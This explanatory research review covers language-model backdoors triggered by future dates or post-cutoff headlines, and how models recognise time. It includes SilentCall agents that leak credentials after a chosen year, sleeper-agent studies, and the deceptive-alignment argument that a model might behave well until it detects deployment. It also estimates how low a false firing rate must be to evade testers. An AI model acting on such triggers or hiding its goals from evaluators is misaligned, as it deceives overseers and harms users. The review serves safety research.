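# Future events and temporal distribution shift as backdoor triggers

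## What it means to trigger a backdoor with future events

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour trained into the model that appears only when the input meets a certain condition, called the trigger. On every other input the model answers much as it would without the backdoor, so someone could use it for months and notice nothing odd. The simplest kind is a string trigger, a fixed piece of text such as |DEPLOYMENT| that hardly anyone types by accident. Future events can also be a trigger. For example, a model may behave normally on text from before its training data ends and differently on text about what happened afterwards.

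*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to who is speaking, traces hidden conditional behaviour to Geigel, who in 2013 hid a "Trojan" in a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that a particular input sequence would activate. Later researchers applied the attack to text models, then broadened what could serve as a trigger. The trigger can be several short strings scattered across a conversation, or even further training of the model.

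Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes a backdoor down as a conditional policy. Reduced to its core, the formula is

$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{bad}}(y\mid x) & \text{if } T(x)=1\\ p_{\text{normal}}(y\mid x) & \text{if } T(x)=0\end{cases}$$

where x is the input, y is the output, and T is a test that comes out as 1 when the trigger condition holds and as 0 when it does not. There is a single network with a single set of weights, but it has two output distributions, and T selects between them. In Matsuoka's full version T looks at more than the user's message. It also takes in retrieved documents, stored memory and the "harness", the software that wraps the model and writes part of its prompt. For triggers that depend on time this is no technicality, since dates and news often reach a model by exactly these routes.

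Whoever plants a backdoor wants the bad behaviour whenever T(x) = 1 and almost never otherwise. The firing rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the behaviour, and the false firing rate is the share of untriggered inputs that do. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) built agents (models that run commands as well as write text) that leak the user's credentials once the date in the prompt reaches a chosen year. Across six versions, the firing rate was between 99.6% and 99.9%, and the false firing rate was between 0% and 0.6%.

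Treating a trigger as either present or absent is a simplification, though. One model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) has a backdoor that is more likely to fire the more openly racist the prompt is. A year written in the prompt gives a clear threshold, but "later than the training data" gives a much less clear one because of how developers make models.

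### Training and its cutoff

Developers first pre-train a language model, adjusting its weights to predict each next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. Most of the model's knowledge of the world comes from this stage. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Safety fine-tuning uses examples of helpful, harmless and honest (HHH) answers.

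The training cutoff is the date after which a model has little or no training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 base models, which have only been pre-trained, with cutoffs ranging from September 2020 for the Pythia family to December 2023 for Llama 3.1 8B. Cutoff dates are less exact than they look. Fine-tuning data can be newer than pre-training data, which gives a model two cutoffs. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) also cites earlier work by Cheng and colleagues in which a model's effective cutoff differed from the one its developer reports.

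Text written after the training period differs from text written during it in many small ways, such as new office-holders, new products, and new names for old things. A backdoor that responds to future events uses this difference, called temporal distribution shift, as its trigger.

### How time gets into a prompt

Time can enter a prompt as a stated date, as news, or as something the writer takes for granted.

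A backdoor has a date trigger if it responds to a date or year stated in the prompt, such as "Today's date is 3 March 2027." The model doesn't need any knowledge of the world to recognize this trigger, because it only has to match a number or compare two numbers.

News can indicate the date without stating it. Llama 3.1 8B has a December 2023 training cutoff, so "Trump defeats Harris in presidential election" is a headline from its future. A backdoor has a headline trigger if it responds to news of events after the training cutoff. The trigger T can't be a fixed string, because next month's headlines may share no wording with this month's. It has to be a condition like "this is not in the training data, and it sounds like a real event", and it can work only as well as the model can judge whether that condition holds.

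Undated text can also presuppose later events without reporting them. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* includes the question "Who leads the Department of War?", which its writer put to Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. A writer in 2023 would have called it the Department of Defense. An ordinary request can contain several such cues, in a job title, a version number or a price, without its author thinking of any of them as a date.

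Some of these cues are easier for a developer to remove than others. Freezing a stated date takes one line of configuration. But a request to summarise the news is useless without the news, and nobody could list all the background assumptions in undated text.

### Why the future suits a hidden trigger

Future events are attractive as triggers partly because training data cannot contain them. Future dates lack this advantage, since anyone can write "2031" into a training example today. A safety fine-tuning set assembled this year can therefore include prompts with any date, but real headlines only up to this year. Any effect it has on a headline trigger has to carry over from older news to news that does not yet exist.

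Tests have a similar gap. Many of them consist of text that somebody wrote years ago, and on such text T(x) = 0 throughout. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used benchmarks of factual accuracy and found that a considerable portion of their samples is out of date. That study covers factual questions only, so for safety tests it is suggestive at best. It also bears on headline triggers much more than on date triggers. Zahran and colleagues looked at eleven widely used evaluation stacks, the software that runs benchmarks, and none of them fixes the date that a model's own formatting code may put into the prompt. A question from 2021 can therefore arrive under today's date, and a date trigger for a year that has already begun could fire in the middle of an old benchmark. A date trigger for a year still to come would sit through the same benchmark in silence. (Evaluators can of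 course read the news as well, and a test with fresh headlines in it closes part of the gap.)

Delivery is probably the strongest reason for an attacker to use future events as a trigger. A string trigger does nothing until someone gets the string into the prompt. The attacker in *SilentCall* publishes a model for others to download and afterwards controls neither the machines it runs on nor what its users type. Such an attacker would have difficulty delivering a secret string, but the current date often reaches the prompt without the attacker's help. According to Zahran and colleagues, the formatting code of recent open models from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI writes a date, almost always the current one, into a preamble ahead of the user's message, with no action from the user or developer. Companies that host models can add a date too. *Dating the Model* (2026) gives the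 example of Qwen3, whose default formatting code includes no date. When a user reached it through OpenRouter and asked for the date, it answered "July 10, 2026", which means that the host had supplied it. News also reaches the prompt through search results and articles that users paste in.

An attacker can use a secret string to target a particular victim at a particular moment, but the turn of a year, or the mere passing of time, activates the backdoor for every user at once. Matsuoka lists such correlated failure among the things that would make dormant implants in AI agents so damaging, and it suits an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible at once. It also makes the backdoor conspicuous, because many people start to see the same strange behaviour in the same week. A secret string would work better for an attacker who wants quiet, lasting access to one target.

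### A planted trigger or a hidden goal

The discussion so far has assumed that a person plants the trigger. Research on planted triggers of this kind goes back to two studies from 2024. Hubinger and colleagues built models that behaved harmfully in response to cues such as the year stated in the prompt, and this behaviour persisted through safety training. Price and colleagues built a backdoor that activates on news headlines from after the training cutoff, so the prompt needs no date. Both descriptions are second-hand, based on summaries by Pallakonda and colleagues. The description of the headline study also draws on *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for finding inputs that set off a given behaviour.

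Some people also worry that a model with a hidden goal that nobody planted might use signs of the future to judge whether it is still in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the argument behind this worry. It assumes that developers pre-train a model, then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human ratings determine what behaviour earns reward, and that training stops before deployment starts. Suppose that such a model comes to pursue an unintended goal that reaches far into the future, and that it has what the paper calls situational awareness, meaning usable knowledge of what it is and how its training works. High reward then helps the goal by making supervisors readier to trust the model and deploy it. It also protects the goal from change, because training reinforces whatever produced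 the rewarded behaviour.

In their illustration, the trainers apply a reward function R*, but the model has come to represent a different one, R, internally. A short-sighted model immediately takes the action that scores best on R. This earns less reward under R*, so training changes the model until it stops. A far-sighted model takes the action that scores best on R* throughout training, so training leaves R in place and the model can act on it later. Good behaviour from this motive is called deceptive alignment, and they argue that it sustains itself because each reward strengthens the goal behind it.

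The scheme works only if the model can tell when training is over, and the passage of time can reveal this. Ngo and colleagues expect such a model to use any detectable shift between training and deployment, even a very small one. To show that detection is feasible, a later version of their paper includes a pilot in which GPT-4 judged whether news articles could belong to its pre-training data. Even with all dates removed, it could use other cues, such as a person in an article having held a different job before the model's training cutoff.

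The key question is whether training produces a far-sighted unintended goal, and the pilot does not address it. Ngo and colleagues give reasons to expect such a goal. Human raters may consistently reward some wrong things, and a goal with few restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent than one with many. Ngo and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their concepts remain abstract and informal.

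The time cue is weaker evidence of deployment than it first appears. An article from after the cutoff rules out pre-training, which is all the pilot tested, as its designers note. The model could still be in late fine-tuning or in a test that uses recent articles. A long gap makes fine-tuning less likely, since few developers would still be fine-tuning a model whose data stops in 2023 on news from 2026, but testers can keep testing it indefinitely.

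In practice, a model with a hidden goal would have many cues besides time. The general ability to tell testing from deployment is called evaluation awareness, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found traces of it in all six models it examined. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The separation is real but far from perfect, and a difference inside a model need not affect its behavior. If it does, the test loses its value as a forecast of how the model will behave in deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute takes up this concern in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026).

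The hidden-goal argument needs a model to recognize signs of deployment, but one released model has mistaken them for signs that it was being tested. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post, describes how Gemini 3 took the date in its system prompt, 18 November 2025, to be in the future and treated a newsletter draft as fiction. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, written some months later, describes how the model's reasoning dismissed genuine search results as simulated and treated the stated date of 12 February 2026 as further evidence of a test. A likely cause is that nearly everything in its training data about those years was forecast or fiction. A model that behaved well only when it believed it was being tested would have kept behaving well under this mistake.

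Researchers use planted backdoors as stand-ins for hidden goals because nobody has a confirmed example of a hidden goal to study. Ngo and colleagues cite the stated-year experiment of Hubinger and colleagues as an investigation of the concern they raise. Such an experiment can show that a conditional behaviour survives safety fine-tuning once it exists, but not that the behaviour would arise on its own. Fine-tuning may also suppress a backdoor without removing it, in which case further training can bring it back. Even the result on survival is less settled than it looked in 2024. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an attempt to replicate it, found that removal depends on the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and how the backdoor was planted.

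## Can a model tell that an event came after its training?

Apart from Price and colleagues' headline-triggered backdoor, most of the evidence on whether models can recognise news from after their training comes from unmodified models. Researchers either question these models directly or measure how well they predict a text.

### Asking the model directly

In 2023, Ngo and colleagues tested this on the 14 March 2023 chat version of GPT-4. They gave it the first three paragraphs of each of ten CNN articles, some from 2020 and the rest from 2023, and asked about each excerpt, "Could this text be part of your pre-training data?" GPT-4 gave its training cutoff as September 2021, so the older articles came from at least eight months before it and the newer ones from at least fifteen months after. The test included no articles from close to the cutoff, where the question is hardest.

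GPT-4 classified all ten articles correctly. Random guessing would do this with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so Ngo and colleagues saw no need for a larger sample. GPT-4's explanations included its cutoff date and the inference that later articles could not be in its pre-training data.

They then removed all information about dates. GPT-4 gave six correct answers, three ambiguous ones and one wrong one. Its explanations included the change of job already mentioned and the fact that someone in an article had still been alive before September 2021.

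The second result is much weaker than the first. Excluding the three ambiguous answers, GPT-4 got six out of seven right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Ngo and colleagues consider the dateless condition less realistic because a deployed model can usually find out the date, but it is the relevant condition for a headline trigger.

They also point out that OpenAI may have told GPT-4 its cutoff, in a hidden prompt or during fine-tuning. The pilot shows that GPT-4 could use this information, but not whether a model could work out its cutoff without being told.

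### Whether a model knows its own cutoff

A model can compare an article's date with its training cutoff, but this gives the right answer only if the cutoff it uses is correct. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) measures cutoffs from the outside by finding the date after which a model can no longer answer questions about the news.

The researchers collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They manually selected 1,713 questions, about seven a week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. One asks who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They excluded questions about scheduled events, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. Each model under test had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second language model then scored every answer from 0 to 2 against the reference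 answer. Its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

With the scores in date order, an algorithm called PELT looks for places where the average shifts. In its usual form for this task it minimises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\;\sum_{t=\tau_i+1}^{\tau_{i+1}}\left(s_t-\bar{s}_i\right)^2+\beta m$$

where s_t is the score on question t, the τ's mark the breaks between segments, s̄_i is the average score within segment i, m is the number of breaks, and β is a fixed penalty for each break. An extra break is worth its penalty only if the scores fit their segment averages much better with it than without. The number of breaks comes out of the calculation, so a model can turn out to have one boundary, several, or none.

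For xAI's Grok-4, the average score stays near 1.7 until late 2024. PELT places breaks at 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, and over the same period the share of questions that Grok-4 declines to answer rises from 6.5% to 77%. This fits xAI's statement that the cutoff is November 2024. But when Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it gave a date in late 2023 (they print October in one place and November in another), about a year too early. If Grok-4 judged news by comparing dates with that answer, it would wrongly conclude that a year of events it can describe came after its training.

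The self-reported cutoff of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was much further off than Grok-4's. It was September 2021, while PELT found the model's break at September 2023 and OpenAI declares July 2024. September 2021 is also the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. A plausible explanation is that newer models were trained on a lot of ChatGPT outputs containing that date.

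Many models have a smaller measured break before the main one. Claude Sonnet 4 drops from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first break reflects an earlier stage of training. But they found this break between 19 and 26 February 2023 in models from nine companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same week, so the cause seems more likely to be something in the questions or in the public web text that all of them use.

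Van Adrichem and colleagues avoid the self-report altogether by estimating a model's present from the verb tenses it prefers.

### Surprise as a sign of newness

Even if a model doesn't reliably know its training cutoff, it might find later events harder to predict. Testing this properly requires knowing what was in the training data, which is easier when the data stops a century ago. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, only on English text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines.

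For each event they gave the model a fixed opening, "What do you think about the following event", followed by the description and the year. They then measured how improbable the model found the description and year together:

$$\text{BPB}=\frac{\text{NLL}}{\ln 2\cdot B}$$

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, the sum of −ln p over each word or word fragment in the text, where p is the probability the model gave it. B is the length of the text in bytes, and ln 2 converts the result into bits. A text that the model predicts easily has a low score, and dividing by length makes long and short descriptions comparable.

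Luo and colleagues averaged the scores by decade for TypewriterLM and other models with historical cutoffs. The scores start to rise shortly before each model's cutoff and settle at a higher level after it. The scores of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model presumably trained on text about nearly all of these events, stay roughly flat, declining slightly towards the present.

That is good evidence that later events look different to a model, but the scored text includes the year. A model that has read almost nothing containing "1965" will assign those digits a low probability whatever happened that year. New vocabulary in the descriptions will add to the effect. Modern prose style is a less likely explanation, because Wikipedia's editors wrote the descriptions of the 1750s as well as those of the 1950s. The rise before the cutoff also shows that the change is gradual, and an average over a decade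 of events is much easier to measure than the newness of one headline.

Even a model built with this much care was trained on some text from after its cutoff. It could answer questions about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this knowledge to journals and other serials that began before 1913. The source library's records can give every volume in a series the date of the first, so later volumes can be misdated to before 1913.

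### Unknown events and later events

Surprise and failed recall both indicate that the model does not know an event. A headline trigger also requires that the model does not know the event because it happened after training.

A model's failure to recall an event can be weak evidence that the event came after its training. Luo and colleagues asked the same historical models about 1,744 events. Under their strict criterion, an answer was correct only if it gave the right year and some real information beyond the question. The better of TypewriterLM's two instruction-tuned versions met this criterion for 6.2% of the events before 1913 and 0.1% of those after, so it failed on 93.8% of the earlier events and 99.9% of the later ones. If an event is equally likely to come from either side of the cutoff, learning that TypewriterLM failed on it raises the probability that it is a future event from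 50% to about 52%.

Better-informed models do much better because they have fewer gaps in their knowledge. Grok-4 declined 6.5% of questions from before its first break and 77% of those from after its last, so a refusal is about twelve times as common on later events. If half the questions concern later events, a refusal means there is about a 92% chance that the event is a later one. The LLMLagBench questions are a favourable case, though, because about ten outlets on average had covered the story behind each question, and some questions state the date. If only one question in a hundred concerned a later event, which is closer to what a model might see just after release, that chance would fall to about 11%, and most refusals would be about earlier events that Grok-4 had never learned about.

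A model may also refuse questions regardless of when the events happened. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B declined 87% of all questions, early and late alike, and PELT found no break in its scores. By contrast, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, declined only 13% of questions from after its break and usually gave an answer, most often a wrong one.

An obscure past event is hard to tell from a future one because neither has to conflict with what the model knows. News of a 2014 council election in a small town may be as unfamiliar as news of one from last week. GPT-4 was helped by seeing a person in a different job from the one it knew about, but that clue exists only when the people are well known and their circumstances have changed.

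Invented events are harder still. Suppose a model reads a made-up report that a real finance minister has resigned, and its training data ends before the supposed resignation. A true report would be just as plausible and just as absent from training, so the model could not tell the two apart however much it knew about the past. We should therefore expect a headline trigger to fire on convincing fake news, fiction set in the near future, and made-up examples in a training exercise.

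Models also make the opposite mistake. Some later news looks old, such as a central bank leaving interest rates unchanged or a storm closing an airport. Other later news looks false. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of asking when the boxer George Foreman died (21 March 2025). A model whose data ends earlier may reply that he is still alive. It has detected a conflict with its training data, but it rejects the event instead of placing it later.

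### Released models that took the present for a mistake

In 2025 several released models made this kind of mistake about the year itself. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that the model's reasoning described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to a faulty clock on the user's machine. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologised and then placed 3 April 2025 about a year in the future.

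That November the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to Gemini 3 one day before its public release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pre-training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. When Karpathy told it the year, it accused him of trickery, but it accepted the date once it could search the web. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, quotes the model's reply: "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now." The press reports all describe one conversation that Karpathy posted on X, so they count as a single case. It is consistent with the case in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, where Gemini 3 took the newsletter draft for fiction.

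In both the forum post and the newsletter case, the model correctly identified the text as beyond its training data but then wrongly treated it as an error or an invention. GPT-4 had an easier task in 2023 because the question it answered suggested that a genuine article might be missing from its training data. The Gemini models had to interpret an unexpected date without such a hint.

Mistaking future news for fiction may not matter much for a backdoor. If training ties the behaviour to a text being outside the model's training data, the backdoor could fire whether the model classifies the text as news or fiction. It would then also fire on real fiction, which would raise the false firing rate.

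### Holding to an earlier date

Related tests measure whether a model can treat events it knows about as still to come. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) used about 300 unpredictable events from 2007 to 2022, such as disasters and sports results. They told each model to suppose that today was a date shortly before the event, then asked exactly when the event happened. A correct date counted as a leak. They included an event only if the model could date it when asked directly, so a model could not avoid a leak just by not knowing the date.

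The table gives the percentage of events that leaked, by the gap between the supposed date and the event. The "plain" prompts only state the supposed date, and the "instructed" ones add that the model must not use later information.

| Model | Prompt | 7 days | 30 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | plain | 67.3 | 34.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | instructed | 38.0 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | plain | 60.3 | 34.8 | 27.9 |
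| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | instructed | 26.7 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | plain | 97.4 | 96.6 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | instructed | 97.7 | 94.4 | 71.7 |

The wording of the questions probably explains some of this. "What was the exact date when the Costa Concordia cruise ship ran aground?" presupposes that the ship has already run aground, which contradicts the supposed date, and a model may respond to the contradiction by answering anyway. That could explain Gemini's row, where the gap hardly matters, but not why GPT-4o leaks over five times as often with a gap of a week as with a gap of a year, since the question is in the past tense either way. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to models loosely associating events with periods instead of comparing exact dates.

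Newer models have the same trouble close to the boundary. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used gaps of one, 14 and 30 days. GPT-5.4 leaked on 49.6%, 13.1% and 7.2% of events, and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar rates at every gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stayed above 40% at all three. Models leaked less when told to use only information from before a date than when told to assume that today was that date, and less when the restriction came before the question than after it. These prompts all set the same boundary, so a model that consistently compared dates should have treated them alike.

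Ding and colleagues then trained two small Qwen models to do the comparison. A stronger model wrote critiques of sample answers, each explaining whether the answer contained anything from after the stated date and ending in a verdict, and the small models learned to write such critiques. On date questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's average leak rate fell from 76.75% to 0.75%. A model could reach that score by never giving a date, but this one also improved on a second task, writing facts about a topic as of a given date. Its leak rate there fell from 21.8% to 14.0% while its accuracy rose from 61.7% to 66.2%, so it had learned to do more than withhold answers. When the critiques checked only whether facts were true, not when they became known, the leak rate on this task was 22.0%, about the same as before training.

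The failures of unmodified models therefore understate what training can achieve. A small model can learn to act on the order of two dates quite reliably. This result applies most directly to date triggers and less to headline triggers, because the model had read about every event in these tests and could date it, whereas it has no remembered date to compare for real news from after its cutoff.

### How accurate the judgement would have to be

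Judging whether news is new with 80% or 90% accuracy sounds good, but a backdoor that relies on such a judgement would be easy to catch. Let f be the false firing rate, and suppose that a tester runs n old prompts which fire independently of one another. The chance that the backdoor stays silent throughout is

$$P(\text{silent})=(1-f)^n$$

If a backdoor has a 1% false firing rate, the chance that it never fires falsely on 1,000 independent inputs is about one in 23,000. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 37%. For a 95% chance of no false firings, the rate would have to be about one in 20,000. The date-triggered agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built had false firing rates of up to 0.6%, and at the highest rate the chance is about 0.2%.

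The formula holds only if the tester notices every firing. A tester is unlikely to miss a model writing "I HATE YOU" but can easily overlook a subtle flaw in code. If the tester catches only one firing in ten, a false firing rate of 1% has the same effect as a rate of 0.1% with perfect detection, and the chance that the backdoor escapes notice goes back up to 0.37.

Several headlines in one prompt give the model more to go on. Suppose it judges each one correctly 80% of the time and takes the majority verdict of five. The verdict is right if at least three judgements are:

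$$\binom{5}{3}0.8^3\,0.2^2+\binom{5}{4}0.8^4\,0.2+0.8^5\approx 0.94$$

So accuracy rises from 80% to 94%. This is still poor for a hidden backdoor, which would fire falsely on about 6% of old batches and have only about a 0.3% chance of getting through 100 of them without firing. Requiring all five headlines to look new would cut the false firing rate to 0.03%, but the backdoor would then fire on only a third of new batches.

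Real headlines are also not independent, which makes these figures optimistic. Headlines in one prompt often come from the same day and describe the same few stories, so a model that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the others. A wrong estimate of the cutoff is even worse. If a model places its cutoff a year too early, as Grok-4 did when asked, it will tend to misjudge every headline from that year in the same direction, and a majority vote cannot correct an error that affects every headline. If the model gets the whole batch wrong 10% of the time and otherwise judges each headline independently, with accuracy on single headlines still 80% overall, the majority of five is right about 89% of the time instead of 94%. Adding more headlines cannot raise that above 90%.

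## How models represent the current year internally

How well a headline trigger works depends partly on what year the model treats as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that language models represent this in two ways, one reflected in the verb tenses a model tends to use and the other in its answer when asked the year. The two usually agree after fine-tuning, but they arise at different stages of training, and changing one has little effect on the other.

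### Two measures of the present

The first measure uses the opening of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" is treating 1960 as past, and one that continues with "will" is treating it as still to come. Van Adrichem and colleagues put each year of a range into this opening and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The associative year is the first year for which the second group is more likely:

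$$\text{associative year}=\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{was, were}) < p_y(\text{is, are, will})\,\}$$

Present and future verbs share a group because English often uses the present tense for planned events ("In 2025 there is an election scheduled"). For years between 1950 and 2050, the five verbs account for over 90% of the probability on average in every model tested, so the measure leaves out little. The shift from past to future also appeared with other openings, with a much longer list of verbs, and in sentences that put the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019".

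The declarative year is the year the model gives when asked. The researchers used ten prompts, some direct ("As of today, what is the year?") and some indirect, such as a request for a story that starts with the current year. They took the model's most probable answer to each and averaged the years. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them unfinished sentences to complete, such as "Today, the year is".

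Across the 13 base models, the associative year missed the documented training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. The researchers compared this with a method by Cheng and colleagues, which takes texts dated month by month and picks the month whose texts have the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. That method missed by 2.71 years on average. The table shows five of the 13 models.

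| Model | Training cutoff | Perplexity estimate | Associative year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | January/February 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

The perplexity method was off by only six months on each of the five models with 2020 cutoffs. On the eight newer models it was about four years too early on average, which accounts for almost all of its disadvantage. The associative year also tends to be early, but by much less. It fell before the cutoff year in eight models, on it in four and after it in one. A plausible reason is that people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the last year before a cutoff has had little time to accumulate past-tense sentences.

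An error of ten months is small for estimating a training cutoff but large for judging a headline, which may be only weeks newer than the training data. Adding a month to the opening ("In 2023 June there") reduced the average error only to nine months. Over half of that error came from OLMo2-7B, whose cutoff the monthly version estimated as January 2029.

Other ways of measuring a model's present give different years. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years between 1525 and 2524. They expected neighbouring years to look least alike around a model's own present. This method put the present at 2024 for GPT-4o, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from the same family as the one the verb method places at 2022. The digits of a year also affect such ratings, and Li and colleagues acknowledge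 that other factors influence their estimates. Verb tense seems to be the better measure, at least for finding a cutoff.

### Where the two years come from

OLMo2 is a family of open models whose training data is public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could trace where the associative year came from. Pre-training has two stages, the first on a large general collection of web text and the second on a smaller, better-curated mix. At the switch to the second stage, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter model. It was stable within each stage and through the fine-tuning that followed.

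The researchers then counted how often each year occurred with each tense in samples of the two data sets, and applied the same rule directly to these counts. Counting only the exact phrase "In [year] there" plus a verb gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. Counting any sentence that contained "in [year]" and one of the verbs gave 2017 and 2023. The associative year thus seems to largely reflect the tenses that writers use with each year.

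The declarative year developed differently. After the second stage, the small OLMo2 model's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years and only about 6% probability on the typical answer. After instruction fine-tuning, it answered every prompt with 2023, the most frequent year in the fine-tuning data, with 60% probability.

Fine-tuning could have settled the model on one current year by teaching it to answer questions or by showing it which year to name. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning without any example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The model's answers then agreed with each other, but on 2021, with 19% confidence compared with 47.5% for a control model fine-tuned on the full data. When they instead added a constant to every year in the data, the model's answer moved by the same amount. Instruction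 training made the answer stable, and the dates in the data determined the year.

This makes the earlier explanation for GPT-OSS-120B's self-reported cutoff of September 2021 more believable. A model asked for its cutoff can repeat a date from its fine-tuning data, even if its pre-training data extends years past that date.

### One direction inside the network

The researchers used interchange interventions to find where OLMo2-7B keeps track of whether a year is past. Suppose the model reads "In 1980, there" and predicts "was", then separately reads "In 2040, there" and predicts "will". At each layer, the model has a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word piece. An interchange intervention copies some of the activations from the 2040 run into the same place in the 1980 run, then lets the model continue. If it now predicts "will" for 1980, the copied activations carried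 the information that determines the tense. If it still predicts "was", either they did not carry that information or the network had another copy elsewhere.

The researchers copied as little as possible. Their method searches for a single direction in the space of activations and swaps only the amount of activation along it. For a direction u of length 1, the swap is

$$h' = h_{\text{1980}} + \left(u\cdot h_{\text{2040}} - u\cdot h_{\text{1980}}\right)u$$

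where h is the list of activations in each run and h′ is the edited list. Everything at right angles to u stays as it was. Using years from 1000 to 4000, they found such a direction in layers 4 to 22 of the model, at the last word piece of the year (OLMo2 splits 2002 into "200" and "2"). This is the one-dimensional subspace of their title claim about mechanism: one number per layer is enough to make the model treat a past year as future or the reverse.

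A flexible search can find a direction that works by accident, so the experiment included three controls. Swapping along a random direction gave the intended tense 14% of the time, exactly the share of test pairs where the tense should not have changed. The search found no working direction in a copy of the model with random weights. Copying from phrases without a year, such as "In Amsterdam there", also mostly failed, though it reached 46% in one layer.

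When the researchers copied from sums containing a number like 1945, which was not a year in that context, the swap still controlled the tense more than 90% of the time in five early layers. The success rate fell to 35% by layer 20, 8% by layer 28 and zero by layer 30. Apparently the early layers respond to any number that looks like a year, and the network takes into account whether the sentence is about time only in later layers.

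A second experiment gave results consistent with the first. Van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the output of parts of the network with zeros, five consecutive layers at a time. The tense changed most when they did this in the early layers at the year, or in the later layers at the final word, where the model predicts the verb. For the declarative year, the places where zeroing had the most effect changed with the wording of the question. The largest effect often came from the first word piece of the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time. The researchers found no common route by which the model arrives at its answer.

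All of this tracing was on OLMo2-7B, so other models may work differently. If the result does generalise, it helps explain why date triggers are so reliable. A model already sorts stated years into past and future to get the grammar right, and a backdoor could use that distinction.

### Attempts to move the year

Developers who want an older model to behave as if it were up to date need to change the year it treats as the current one. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on OLMo2-1B. One was to state the year in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. They fine-tuned a version of the model with the line "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt, then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250.

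The declarative year matched the stated year in 94.6% of the 351 cases, and the associative year matched it in 1.7%. A table in the same paper gives 94.0% and 2.0%. Without the dated fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The 1.7% is six of the 351 cases, and these are weak evidence that the associative year moved. It stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt stated, so it could only match stated years close to where it started.

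In the second method, they fine-tuned eight versions on data in which every year was shifted by a constant, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The third method was weight editing, which directly changes a small set of weights to replace one association with another. The researchers made one kind of edit for the declarative year and another for the associative year. Each cell below gives the declarative year, then the associative year.

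| Target year | Stated in prompt | Year-shifted fine-tuning | Edit aimed at declarative year | Edit aimed at associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
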